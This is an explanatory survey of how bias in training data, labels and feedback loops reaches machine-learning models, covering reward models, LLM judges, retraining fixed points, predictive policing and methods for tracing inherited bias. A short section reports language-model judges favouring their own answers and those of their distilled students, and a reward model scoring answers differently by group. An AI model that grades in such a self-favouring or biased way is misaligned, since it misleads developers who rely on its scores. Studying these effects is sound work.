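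A bias in the reward does not always reach the language model. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model identical answers to prompts that differed only in the race or sex they mentioned. The answers scored about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black one, or a man instead of a woman. That gap has no effect in GRPO, a common training method, because GRPO compares answers only with others to the same prompt, and all of those scores shift by the same amount. But each answer also scored higher, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, with the prompt the language model had written it for. This difference does affect training, because it rewards the model for writing differently for different groups.

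### Models that judge other models

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use one language model, called the judge, to score another's answers. The judge's scores then replace the test labels. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists errors these judges make, such as favouring an answer because of its position, giving higher scores to answers that fit a stereotype, and undervaluing expressions from unfamiliar cultures. It warns that these errors can grow if developers also use the scores as training data.

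Sorokovikova and colleagues showed models a multiple-choice question and a user's answer, said that the user was a man or a woman, and asked if the answer was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the models accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong. If such a model graded answers to compare a tutoring program's male and female pupils, it would make the female pupils look better at the subject than they were.

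Many judges, though not all, also favour their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared the scores judges gave their own answers with the scores other judges gave those answers. On one benchmark, the judges' scores for themselves ranged from 38% below the others' scores to 90% above. Using a different model as the judge avoids direct self-preference, but the judge may still be related to the model it scores. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on text from a larger one. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges clearly favoured their own students, particularly on subjective questions, and that the effect was hard to detect.

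Shared training data can do harm even if the judge has no preference for its relatives. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions. A related model that learned the same mistakes is also right 80% of the time, and it agrees with the judge on every question. An unrelated model is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the judge's. It agrees with the judge when both are right or both are wrong:

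0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77%

The judge would give the worse model 100% and the better one 77%. The automated outlines of neck scans inflated a related model's score in the same way. A panel of judges helps only if their mistakes differ, but most leading models are trained on some of the same public text, such as the web archive Common Crawl.

Researchers have measured these effects mainly on general questions, and much less on how judges treat demographic groups. If the judge and the judged model both learned from the web that women are younger and less experienced than men, the judge is unlikely to mark down a résumé that portrays a woman that way. Sorokovikova and colleagues could catch their judges' mistakes because exam questions have an answer key, but most of the open-ended tasks that developers give to model judges do not.

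## Why a gap can persist through retraining

Lenders, employers and police forces usually retrain their models on new records, which the old model's decisions helped produce. An old inequality may fade over successive rounds of retraining or persist indefinitely, depending on how strongly the model affects its own data and whether outside conditions keep adding to the gap.

### Retraining and fixed points

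*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. One of the paper's examples is a bank that charges higher interest to people its model classifies as risky. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so more of these people default, and they look riskier in the bank's next dataset.

In repeated retraining, an organisation uses its current model, collects the resulting data, fits the next model to those data as closely as possible, and starts again. A model is a fixed point, or performatively stable, if this procedure returns the same model. A stable model fits the data it helped produce at least as well as any other model does, so an organisation that tests it on the latest records will find no reason to change it.

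Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single fixed point if two conditions hold. First, the training penalty must be smooth and curve upwards around one minimum. Second, the most the data can move when the model changes by one unit, multiplied by the most the best-fitting model can move when the data change by one unit, must be below 1. If this product is 0.6, each round of retraining removes at least 40% of the remaining distance to the fixed point.

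Cut-offs can break these conditions. Suppose a school gives extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of dropping out is at least 50%. Everyone who gets help graduates, and everyone else drops out. If the first model predicts that all pupils will drop out, the school helps them and they graduate. The next model, trained on those outcomes, predicts that pupils will graduate, so the school stops helping and they drop out. Retraining alternates between the two models forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such abrupt changes in outcomes are common because decision-makers often act on a threshold.

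A fixed point can be a poor model. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay if the model had no influence, and each point by which a prediction departs from 50% moves the real rate another 0.2 points in the same direction. A formula from Perdomo and colleagues gives a stable model that predicts 62.5% and 37.5%, and those rates then occur, so the gap is 25 points instead of 20. A model that predicted 66.7% and 33.3% would push the real rates further apart, to 63.3% and 36.7%. It would also have a slightly lower squared error, because outcomes are easier to predict when their rates are further from 50%. A bank that looked for the model that is most accurate once deployed would therefore widen the gap.

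*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which the only stable model (the fixed point of retraining) has the highest error of all possible models, when each is scored on the data it produces. Developers may still stop at that model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data that model produces, whereas finding the best model requires comparing it with every alternative.

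### What the world adds each round

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when a model's influence is large. The paper divides the average outcome for cases with features x into two parts:

average outcome = α f*(x) + β f(x)

Here f(x) is the current model's prediction and β is the strength of its influence. The "stable signal" f*(x), with weight α, is the part that does not depend on the model. In Hardt's example of a video platform, people watch a video partly because it is good, and partly because the platform predicted a long watch time and displayed the video prominently.

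If the platform trains on squared error, the next prediction equals this average outcome. Developers often add a penalty δ on large predictions, which shrinks the result:

next f(x) = [α f*(x) + β f(x)] / (1 + δ)

Hardt does not apply this rule to differences between groups, so what follows is an extension of the paper and not one of its results. Average both sides over group A, do the same for group B, and subtract. If the model influences both groups equally and the mix of features in each group stays the same, then

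next gap = s + b × current gap

Here b = β/(1 + δ) is the share of the current gap that the model carries into the next round. The term s is the amount added each round from outside the model, equal to α/(1 + δ) times the gap in the stable signal. The table shows how a gap, in percentage points, changes from round to round when b = 0.6.

| Round | World adds nothing (s = 0) | World adds 6 points (s = 6) | World adds 6 points, after a reset to zero |
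|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 15 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 15 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 15 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 15 | 14.9 |

The first case resembles Peng and colleagues' "bad legacy", and retraining removes most of the gap within a few rounds. In the second case, the original cause continues, for example because employers still pay one group less. The gap stays at s/(1 − b), or 6/0.4 = 15 points, although that cause adds only 6. In the third case, the developers correct the model once and then resume ordinary retraining, and most of the gap returns within three rounds.

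If b is 1 and s is 0, a 15-point gap stays at 15 points, even though nothing outside the model causes it any longer. If b is 1 and s is 6, the gap grows by 6 points a round until it reaches a limit, such as when one group gets no loans. Predictions can also push outcomes in the opposite direction, as when a school helps the pupils it expects to fail. If b is −0.6 and s is 6, a 15-point gap becomes −3, then 7.8, then 1.3, and eventually settles at 3.75.

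Hardt also lets the strength of the influence, b, vary with the features, so feedback alone can create a gap. Suppose the stable signal contributes 20 points in both groups, but b is 0.6 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The predictions settle at 20/(1 − 0.6) = 50 for A and 20/(1 − 0.5) = 40 for B.

Once a gap has settled, developers cannot infer its cause from its size. A steady gap of 15 points could result from s = 6 and b = 0.6, or from s = 15 and no feedback. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to separate s from b while the gap is still changing. After the reset in the table, the gap goes from 0 to 6 to 9.6, so b = (9.6 − 6)/(6 − 0) = 0.6. This works only if s and b stay constant over those rounds and the developers can measure the gaps precisely.

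Hardt's main result is encouraging. Retraining converges whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can control even very strong feedback. The model then ranks cases by the stable signal, although its predicted values may be inaccurate. For example, if clicks depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and only 10% on the item's quality, the model still eventually ranks items by quality.

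The stable signal is whatever does not depend on the model. In hiring, this includes both an applicant's skill and the prejudice of managers who mark down the same group every year. Retraining cannot distinguish between them, because both enter the equation as f*. A larger penalty would shrink the gap in points along with everyone's predictions, but would leave the groups in the same order.

### Applicants who never get a label

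The gap formula assumes that every outcome is recorded. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can go wrong when labels are selective, as when a lender has no outcomes for the applicants it rejected.

In one lending example, every applicant would repay. A feature x equals 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. The model's score is θ × x, where θ ranges from 0 to B, and the lender accepts scores of at least 0. If θ starts above 0, the lender accepts only the 10%. They all repay, and training on their repayments raises θ to B. With B = 5, the model's predicted chance of repayment is 99.3% for accepted applicants and 0.7% for rejected ones. The lender accepts the same people in the next round and they repay again, so the model doesn't change.

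The model would score almost perfectly on the recorded outcomes, even though the lender turns away nine in ten applicants, all of whom would have repaid. If every applicant had a label, training would choose θ = 0 and the lender would accept them all. Nobody's behaviour changes in this example, so the missing labels cause the whole problem.

The example relies on a very rigid model, which can raise its estimate for one type of applicant only by lowering it for the other. A more flexible model could avoid this mistake, but the records would not prevent it. The same applies to the earlier bank if a model copies its officers' refusal of group B's middling applicants.

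Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious form of retraining. It uses the recorded label for each accepted applicant. For a rejected one, it assumes a range of possible repayment rates and trains against the worst case in that range, which discourages confident predictions about people the lender knows little about. The range comes from similar applicants whom the lender has accepted at some point:

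lowest rate = p − L × d

highest rate = p + L × d

Here p is the repayment rate of the accepted applicants, d is the distance between their features and the rejected person's, and L is the most the repayment rate can change per unit of distance. If p is 80%, L is 0.15 and d is 1, the rejected person's rate is between 65% and 95%. The method keeps the range between 0% and 100%, and the range narrows as the lender accepts more kinds of applicants.

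The researchers tested this in a simulated loan market based on US credit scores for Black and white people, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Training penalized unequal average scores between the groups. Of the methods they compared, theirs came closest to a model trained on everyone's labels. Reusing old records of accepted applicants worked no better than using only the latest ones.

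The method guarantees only that the model stays within a certain distance of the fixed point that full labels would produce. The model may not settle, and the fixed point itself may not be a good model. The lender also needs to know L. If it uses a strict cut-off, it cannot learn L from accepted applicants alone, but it could estimate L by accepting a few people at random. In the simulation, setting L 50% too high increased the distance to the fixed point from 0.21 to 0.28 but hardly affected the error. If L is set too low, the true rate may lie outside the assumed range, and the guarantee no longer holds.

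Some organisations fill in the missing labels with their own decisions. A bank that blocks an application never finds out whether it was fraud, but commonly labels it as fraud when training the next model. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) tested this practice in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, using more than 500,000 real applications for online bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent.

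The researchers trained and evaluated models in four successive periods. In each, they set the cut-off so that the model wrongly flagged 5% of honest applicants in the validation data. Those data contained the same false labels, so the measured rate stayed at 5%. Against the true labels, the rate for older applicants rose from 8% to 30%, and the gap between age groups widened. Using separate cut-offs to equalise the measured rates did not stop the gap from growing. Discarding older training data seemed to bring the measured and true rates closer together, but it widened the gap between the groups.

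### Police patrols and crime records

Officers record more crime where they patrol, and predictive policing programs use those records to decide where to send the next patrols. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a large US vendor, to drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac estimated actual drug use from a national health survey and found it fairly even across the city.

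The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The predictions became increasingly concentrated on the areas the algorithm had already chosen.

Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime and that people do not always use drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that the loop does not depend on the drug-use estimates. She is right, because the loop requires only that patrols increase recorded crime. But the claim that patrols would be out of proportion to actual drug use does depend on those estimates.

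The news organisation The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for police. PredPol's founders later compared their software with human analysts in Los Angeles and reported that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or the analysts chose the hot spots. But the analysts may have had the same bias, and the comparison did not examine how patrols shift when the software is used for a long time.

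*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A and each black ball for one in area B. Every day, the police draw a ball to decide where to send their only officer, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

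Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. Chance affects the long-run split of patrols, but area A's share averages 60%. The effect of the old records therefore never fades, as when b is 1 and s is 0 in the gap formula.

A small real difference between A and B has a much larger effect on where patrols go. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, all the patrols eventually go to B. With half of the patrols, B supplies 52.4% of new records. With 60%, it supplies 62.3%. B's share of patrols keeps growing because patrols follow the records, and its share of new records is larger than its share of patrols.

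Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they do not depend on where officers go. If these reports and officers' discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols, close to its 52.4% share of crime. The error is larger when the areas differ more. For two parts of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.36 drug incidents a day, the first would get about 66% of patrols, compared with its 61% share of incidents.

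Ensign and colleagues removed the feedback loop in their simulations by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to patrols, for example 90% of those from an area that gets 90% of the visits. But this assumes that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues. In that simulation, districts where victims reported less got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate.

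Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore using real crime records. They compared PredPol's method with traditional hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes cluster, and found feedback loops in both. On average, PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven of eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five. The researchers concluded that it amplified bias faster and might do worse in the long run. But in five settings, the racial gap in patrols grew fastest with a hot-spot map of the previous month's crimes. In some settings the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so a feedback loop does not always work against the group people expect.

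### Models trained on generated data

A model's output can also become training data even when the model isn't used to make decisions about people. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of people who post automatically tagged photographs online. A developer then collects the photographs and their tags to train the next tagging model.

Suppose a dataset contains pictures of women who work in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the pictures shows which are which. The most accurate model tags every woman as a nurse, and those tags make the next dataset more lopsided. A model that assigned the tags at random in the original proportions would keep the ratio at two to one, but it would be right only 56% of the time. The model that always chooses "nurse" would be right 67% of the time, so it would score higher on an ordinary accuracy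 test even though it amplifies the bias.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on this process. Suppose people label m new examples in each round and the model labels k, and no model is ever more biased than its training data by more than δ. The total increase in bias then stays below

δ × (m + k) / m

If the model labels 80% of the new examples, the limit is 5δ, which is low enough to keep the loop under control only when δ is small.

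The experiments show both cases. In one, the researchers used pictures of activities, such as cooking, for which the dataset labelled 60% to 80% of the people as female. The average was 70%, but the first model predicted "female" for 90%. After 16 rounds of retraining, the figure was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and 95% when it labelled half. Most of the increase from 70% came before any feedback. For activities with mostly men, the predictions shifted towards "male".

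In another experiment, half the pictures showed dogs, and the share of "dog" predictions rose by no more than 0.8 points. The models also became more accurate over 90 rounds because the dataset kept growing, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

Taori and Hashimoto found a similar pattern in text when they repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2, partly on its own output. They used quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive writing. When the model searched for the most likely continuation, the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When it sampled words according to their probabilities, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

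More recent work suggests that a supply of new human data can stabilise such loops. Hardt analyses a language model that trains in each round on a mixture of its own text (a share λ) and new human text. Each round multiplies the distance between the model's word probabilities and those of human writers by λ. Even if 80% of the text comes from the model, the distance halves in about three rounds. With no new human text, the model does not change.

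Developers who keep all their earlier data make slower progress. If 20% of the data they add each round is fresh, halving the distance eventually takes 32 times as many rounds as they have already completed. These results assume unlimited data, a perfect fit and text sampled from the model's probabilities, so they do not cover a model that always picks the most likely answer.

Fresh human text also brings back the bias people wrote into it. In the gap formula, b is now λ and s is (1 − λ) times the gap in human writing, so the fixed gap, s/(1 − b), equals the gap in human writing.

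## Methods for tracing inherited bias

Researchers cannot tell what caused a gap between groups from its size alone. To trace the cause, they need either data from outside the dataset, such as a second measurement of the same people, or an assumption they can defend.

### Checking the label against a second outcome

The most direct check requires a second outcome for the same people, one that the suspected bias is less likely to have affected. Researchers compare members of different groups who have the same recorded label or score and see whether their second outcomes also match. Obermeyer and colleagues did this by comparing the health of patients with equal predicted spending.

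A second outcome can also replace the original label in training, as it did in research on knee arthritis. Doctors grade arthritis from X-rays on scales that were developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or the grade might miss physical damage in the knee. To find out which, researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict the pain each patient reported, and tested it on 1,295 others.

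Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. The gap was 9.7 points among knees that doctors graded the same, and 6.1 points among knees that the network scored the same. The grade accounted for 9% of the original gap and the network's score for 43%. Since the network's only input was the image, this suggests that X-rays show causes of pain that the grade omits. The network might instead have detected patients' race from the image and predicted more pain for Black patients. But it also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race, so detecting race cannot be the whole explanation.

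The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, and the researchers could not establish which features of the knee it used. Reported pain is also an imperfect measure, since two people may describe the same pain differently. The check fails altogether if the second outcome has the same bias as the first. For example, an employer who compared managers' ratings with promotions decided by the same managers would probably find that the two agreed, even if both were biased.

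### Judges who receive similar cases

When an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed, researchers can sometimes use differences between the decision-makers to trace bias. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, did this for New York City, where courts assign bail judges to defendants almost at random. The judges are supposed to release most defendants before trial while limiting misconduct, such as missing a court date or being arrested again. Arnold and colleagues wanted to compare the release rates of white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

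Invented figures for one judge show the problem.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 20 | 30 |
| Released | 84 | 71 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 12 | 15 |
| Release rate of those who would commit misconduct | 60% | 50% |
| Release rate of those who would not | 90% | 80% |

The judge's release rate is 13 percentage points higher for white defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap is 10 points, and the other 3 reflect the difference in risk. Court records show how many defendants were released and the misconduct that followed, but they don't contain the figures in the second row, which are needed to calculate the last two rows.

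Random assignment makes it possible to estimate that row, because strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose judges who release 80% of Black defendants find misconduct among 24% of those released, and judges who release 90% find it among 27%. If that trend continues, a judge who released everyone would find 30%, which is the average risk for all Black defendants. The researchers repeat this for white defendants and calculate, for each judge and group:

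release rate of those who would commit misconduct = (release rate × misconduct rate among those released) / average risk

In the real data, the release rates differed by 6.8 percentage points. By the most conservative estimate, discrimination accounted for 4.2 points (62%) of that gap, and 87% of judges discriminated against Black defendants. Adjusting for characteristics such as criminal history and type of charge lowered the 4.2-point estimate by 0.7 points. Arnold and colleagues consider that adjustment a mistake for their purpose, because discrimination can work through those characteristics.

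The estimate depends on how the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges. It also covers only bail decisions. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, Black defendants will have more new arrests, and the method treats the resulting difference in risk as a legitimate reason for detention. Arnold and colleagues say they hold such earlier discrimination constant to isolate what a change in bail decisions could fix.

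The same approach works for an algorithm that recommends whom to release, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull show in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. Let D be 1 if the algorithm recommends release, and Q be 1 if the defendant would not commit misconduct. For each race,

P(D = 1 | Q = 1) = P(D = 1) + Cov(D, Q) / P(Q = 1)

The researchers can read P(D = 1) from the algorithm's output. They have to estimate the other two quantities, the average of Q and the covariance of Q with D, from the quasi-random assignment of judges.

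### Direct and inherited discrimination

The economists Bohren, Hull and Imas divide total discrimination into two parts. Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats people differently because of their group. Systemic discrimination enters the decision through characteristics that earlier stages made unequal.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 equally qualified people from group B apply for a job. Companies had previously given internships to 80 of the applicants from group A but only 40 from group B.

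| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Had an internship | 80 | 40 |
| Hired, of those with an internship | 60 (75%) | 28 (70%) |
| Hired, of those without one | 5 (25%) | 12 (20%) |
| Hired in total | 65 | 40 |

The manager hires 25 more people from group A. The direct part of this gap is the 5-point difference between applicants with the same internship record. If 80 members of group B had also had internships, the manager would have hired 60 members of group B, so the other 20 points come from the unequal internships. A manager who treated the groups identically would still reproduce those 20 points, as would a model that uses internships as an input and ignores group membership.

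A correspondence experiment with matched résumés would find only the 5 points, because the researchers would give both applicants the same internship record. To find the full 25, they need a measure of who is qualified that the earlier stage did not affect. If internships teach skills the job requires, unequal access to them also leaves fewer people in group B qualified, and a comparison of qualified applicants leaves out everyone who missed the chance to qualify.

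### Paths in a causal graph

Causal path analysis extends this calculation to longer chains. Researchers draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it affects, for example from group to internship, from internship to hiring, and directly from group to hiring. They decide which paths are unfair, estimate the strength of each arrow and calculate how a prediction would change if a person's group changed along the unfair paths only. A stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, covers every path. In the notation of *The Fragility of Fairness*, where A is the group, a model meets this standard if

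P(Ŷ(A = 1) ≠ Ŷ(A = 0)) = 0

so no prediction would differ if the person had belonged to the other group.

These results depend on the graph. The internship calculation was based on the assumption that an internship itself raises an applicant's chance of being hired by 50 points. But internships might have no effect, and the manager might instead favour people with family contacts at the company, who also find internships more easily. The table could be the same in that case, but giving group B more internships would not raise its hiring rate. If the file does not record contacts, the employer cannot tell the two explanations apart.

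Researchers can test parts of a causal graph. If the graph has no path connecting two variables, a correlation between them is evidence against it, and a programme that awarded internships at random could measure the effect represented by one arrow. But Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), who describe fairness work at Facebook in *Fairness On The Ground*, object that these methods are very sensitive to the graph's structure, which in most cases nobody can verify from data. For a developer with only one dataset, path analysis is more useful for making assumptions explicit than for determining where a gap came from.

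### How much bias would overturn a result

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how much bias it would take to change their conclusion, then consider whether that much is plausible. They don't need to know the exact amount of bias. Fogliato and colleagues worked out such limits by hand for COMPAS.

*The Fragility of Fairness* automates the calculation. An auditor needs only each person's group, recorded label and prediction, not the model or its inputs. The auditor draws a graph of how the suspected bias arises and sets its size, such as the share of wrong labels. A program finds the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure that the data allow. The auditor repeats this with larger amounts of bias until the range is too wide to support the original finding.

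For example, the earlier model that copied managers' decisions had a true positive rate of 100% in both groups on the recorded labels. It accepted 350 people from group B, so if another k people in that group were qualified but recorded as unqualified, the true rate would be 350/(350 + k). With 20 such errors, 1% of the file, the gap between the groups could be 5.4 points. With 39, it could pass 10 points. An employer who considers a 10-point gap unacceptable can therefore trust the result only with good reason to believe that fewer than 2% of the labels are wrong.

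*The Fragility of Fairness* covers three problems, which are wrong labels, selection bias and outcomes affected by an organisation's other policies. As an example of the third, a bank may approve loans with a fair model but set interest rates with an older one that charges one group more, causing more of its members to default. Of 14 common fairness datasets, all had at least one of these problems and about 60% had all three.

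For a model trained to satisfy equalised odds on *Adult*, the paper allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. The largest possible violation then reached the measure's maximum. Across the datasets, demographic parity was the most robust measure. Measures of predictive parity, which compare how often a given prediction is right in each group, were the least robust.

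These limits describe the worst case, in which every error falls where it does the most damage. Additional assumptions can narrow the range. The paper recommends starting with as few assumptions as possible and then adding more, so that the auditor can see which ones most affect the result.

### Warning signs in the dataset itself

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes measures that need no outside information and combines them into a "Data Bias Profile". The first is the difference between the groups' shares of the data. If A is the advantaged group and B the disadvantaged one, it is

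P(G = A) − P(G = B)

To check for proxies, the researchers train a model to predict group membership from the other features and report its AUC, the measure Isley and colleagues used for gender.

To measure label bias, researchers train a model on the recorded labels and compare how well it separates favourable from unfavourable cases within and across two groups, A and B. They average two differences. The first is the model's AUC within group A minus its AUC within group B. The second is the chance that a favourable case from A scores above an unfavourable one from B, minus the chance that a favourable case from B scores above an unfavourable one from A.

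In the two-group hiring example, suppose the features show who is qualified but not whom the managers overlooked. The model ranks every pair correctly in group A. In group B, it gives the 150 overlooked applicants the same score as the 350 whom managers approved. Counting ties as half, its AUC in group B is therefore 0.88. The comparisons between groups show no difference, and the measure is about 0.06.

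That is a warning sign, but not proof of label bias. A test that works less well for group B would also lower that group's AUC, even if every label were right. And if the features reveal exactly whom the managers overlooked, the model predicts their decisions perfectly in both groups and the measure is zero despite the bias. Similarly, the measure of representation can't detect selection bias on its own. If group B makes up 10% of a file, the value is 0.8 whether B is 10% or half of the applicants, so a developer also needs population figures.

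The experiments behind the profile are more persuasive than its use as a detector. The researchers removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and strengthened or weakened proxies. They added proxies by creating features from group membership plus random noise. Label bias combined with proxies could do far more harm than underrepresentation, probably because proxies let a model apply the penalty specifically to the disadvantaged group, as in the earlier two-college example.

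### The standards human labellers apply

If people label the data, a developer can check whether the labellers hold groups to different standards. Comparing error rates is a poor way to do this. In Bakalar and colleagues' example, labellers decide whether posts break a rule against bullying. A group that posts many harmless messages such as "Happy birthday!" will have a low false positive rate, because nobody mistakes those messages for bullying.

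Bakalar and colleagues use signal detection theory, a model from psychology, to estimate the standard directly. It needs labels for a sample of posts from each group and an expert's decision on the same posts. The theory assumes that each post gives the labeller an impression of some strength, and that the labeller marks it as bullying if the impression exceeds a threshold t. Impressions from harmless posts follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and those from bullying posts follow one with an average of d′. Both have a standard deviation of 1. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the error rates give both unknowns:

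t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate)

If φ is the share of posts that really are bullying, the labeller behaves as though missing one were c times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless post:

c = [(1 − φ)/φ] × exp(−t × d′ + d′²/2)

This corresponds to removing a post once the probability that it is bullying reaches 1/(1 + c). The figures below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
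|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that are bullying | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| False negative rate | 30.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| t | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Probability at which labellers remove a post | 40% | 20% | 50% |

Labellers are stricter with group B than with group A. They also remove B's posts on much weaker evidence than C's, but comparing error rates would not reveal this because the rates for B and C are identical.

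The estimate will be wrong if the impressions do not follow two such curves, for instance if posts are either obvious or ambiguous. A low d′ for one group is hard to interpret, because its posts may be difficult to judge or the labellers may be careless with them. The expert's decisions must also be sound. In this example, comparing labels with those decisions tests only whether labellers applied the written rule correctly, so it would not detect a rule that is itself unfair to one group.

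### Finding the training examples behind an output

Training-data attribution works backwards from a model's output to the examples that contributed to it. In principle, a developer could remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but repeating this for millions of examples would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and an output z′,

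influence of z on z′ = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which a case pushes the model's parameters, and H is the curvature of the average training loss around the final parameters.

Influence functions can estimate the effect of removing a record very accurately in simple cases. For example, if managers mark 65 of 100 identical applicants as suitable, the best prediction is 0.65. With one unfavourable record removed, the estimated prediction is 0.6565, and retraining gives 0.6566. But with 30 unfavourable records removed, adding up the separate estimates gives 0.845, while retraining gives 0.929. This larger error matters because inherited bias usually comes from many records at once.

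In neural networks, even the individual estimates are less reliable. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain that the formula for influence functions assumes training has reached a true minimum, which it rarely does. They tested three versions of the method on small language models. They trained one model on a full set of texts and another on the same texts with every example of a certain property removed, such as a type of grammatical construction. After confirming that the model learned the property from those examples, they checked whether influence functions could identify them. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property, and the results varied between settings. The test did not involve social bias.

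*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. Results can also depend on the method, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

Work on social bias has often used simpler techniques, such as counting what the training data contains. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a training dataset of 400 million captioned images from the web. For each of more than 2,000 kinds of person, such as "sailor", it calculated the share of matching images that showed women. It then measured how strongly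 CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images, associated the same words with men or women.

A straight line fitted to the data predicted 60–70% of the variation in the models' gender bias. This is strong evidence that the models' associations follow the data. The figure measures how closely the two vary together, not how much of the bias the data caused, so a model that doubled every imbalance would still fit a line perfectly. The researchers did not retrain any model on altered data. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few images of non-white people matched the words.

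Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, looked for a few training labels that, if reversed, would change the prediction for one person. Their method ranks the training examples by their estimated effect on that prediction and by how similarly they and the person's data activate the network. It then reverses the labels of the top-ranked examples and retrains the network. On four larger datasets, including *Adult* and COMPAS, they changed at most 0.1% of the labels and altered 9–22% of the predictions they tested. Influence functions were too slow to compare, taking from just under an hour to 70 hours per person on a small student dataset.

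If reversing some training labels changes a model's prediction, the original prediction depended on those labels. Someone still has to establish whether the labels were wrong, because reversing correct labels can also change a prediction.

Other researchers have adapted influence functions to study groups and labellers. *IFFair* (2025) sums each training example's influence over all members of a group, which helps identify records that benefit one group at another's expense. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions can detect labellers' biases in the preference data used to train reward models.

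A developer who retrains a model to confirm such a result needs a comparison model. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports inconsistent effects from fine-tuning language models on text with less gender bias. Much of the apparent improvement may have come from fine-tuning itself, so the developer should also fine-tune a copy of the original model on the unaltered text.

### An order of checks for one dataset

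Suppose an employer plans to train a model on a file of past applicants, each labeled suitable or unsuitable. The checks below start with the label because most of the later checks depend on it.

1. Find out who recorded the label, what decision it recorded and what the employer wants it to stand for.
2. Obtain a second outcome for a sample of applicants, such as a work test that assessors mark without names. Compare the groups at equal ratings, and use signal detection theory if the assessors' decisions can serve as a reference.
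3. Establish who is missing and which earlier decision removed them. If the company assigned applicants to interviewers more or less at random, compare strict interviewers with lenient ones.
4. Look for unequal opportunities behind the features, such as internships, and write down which causal paths the analysis assumes.
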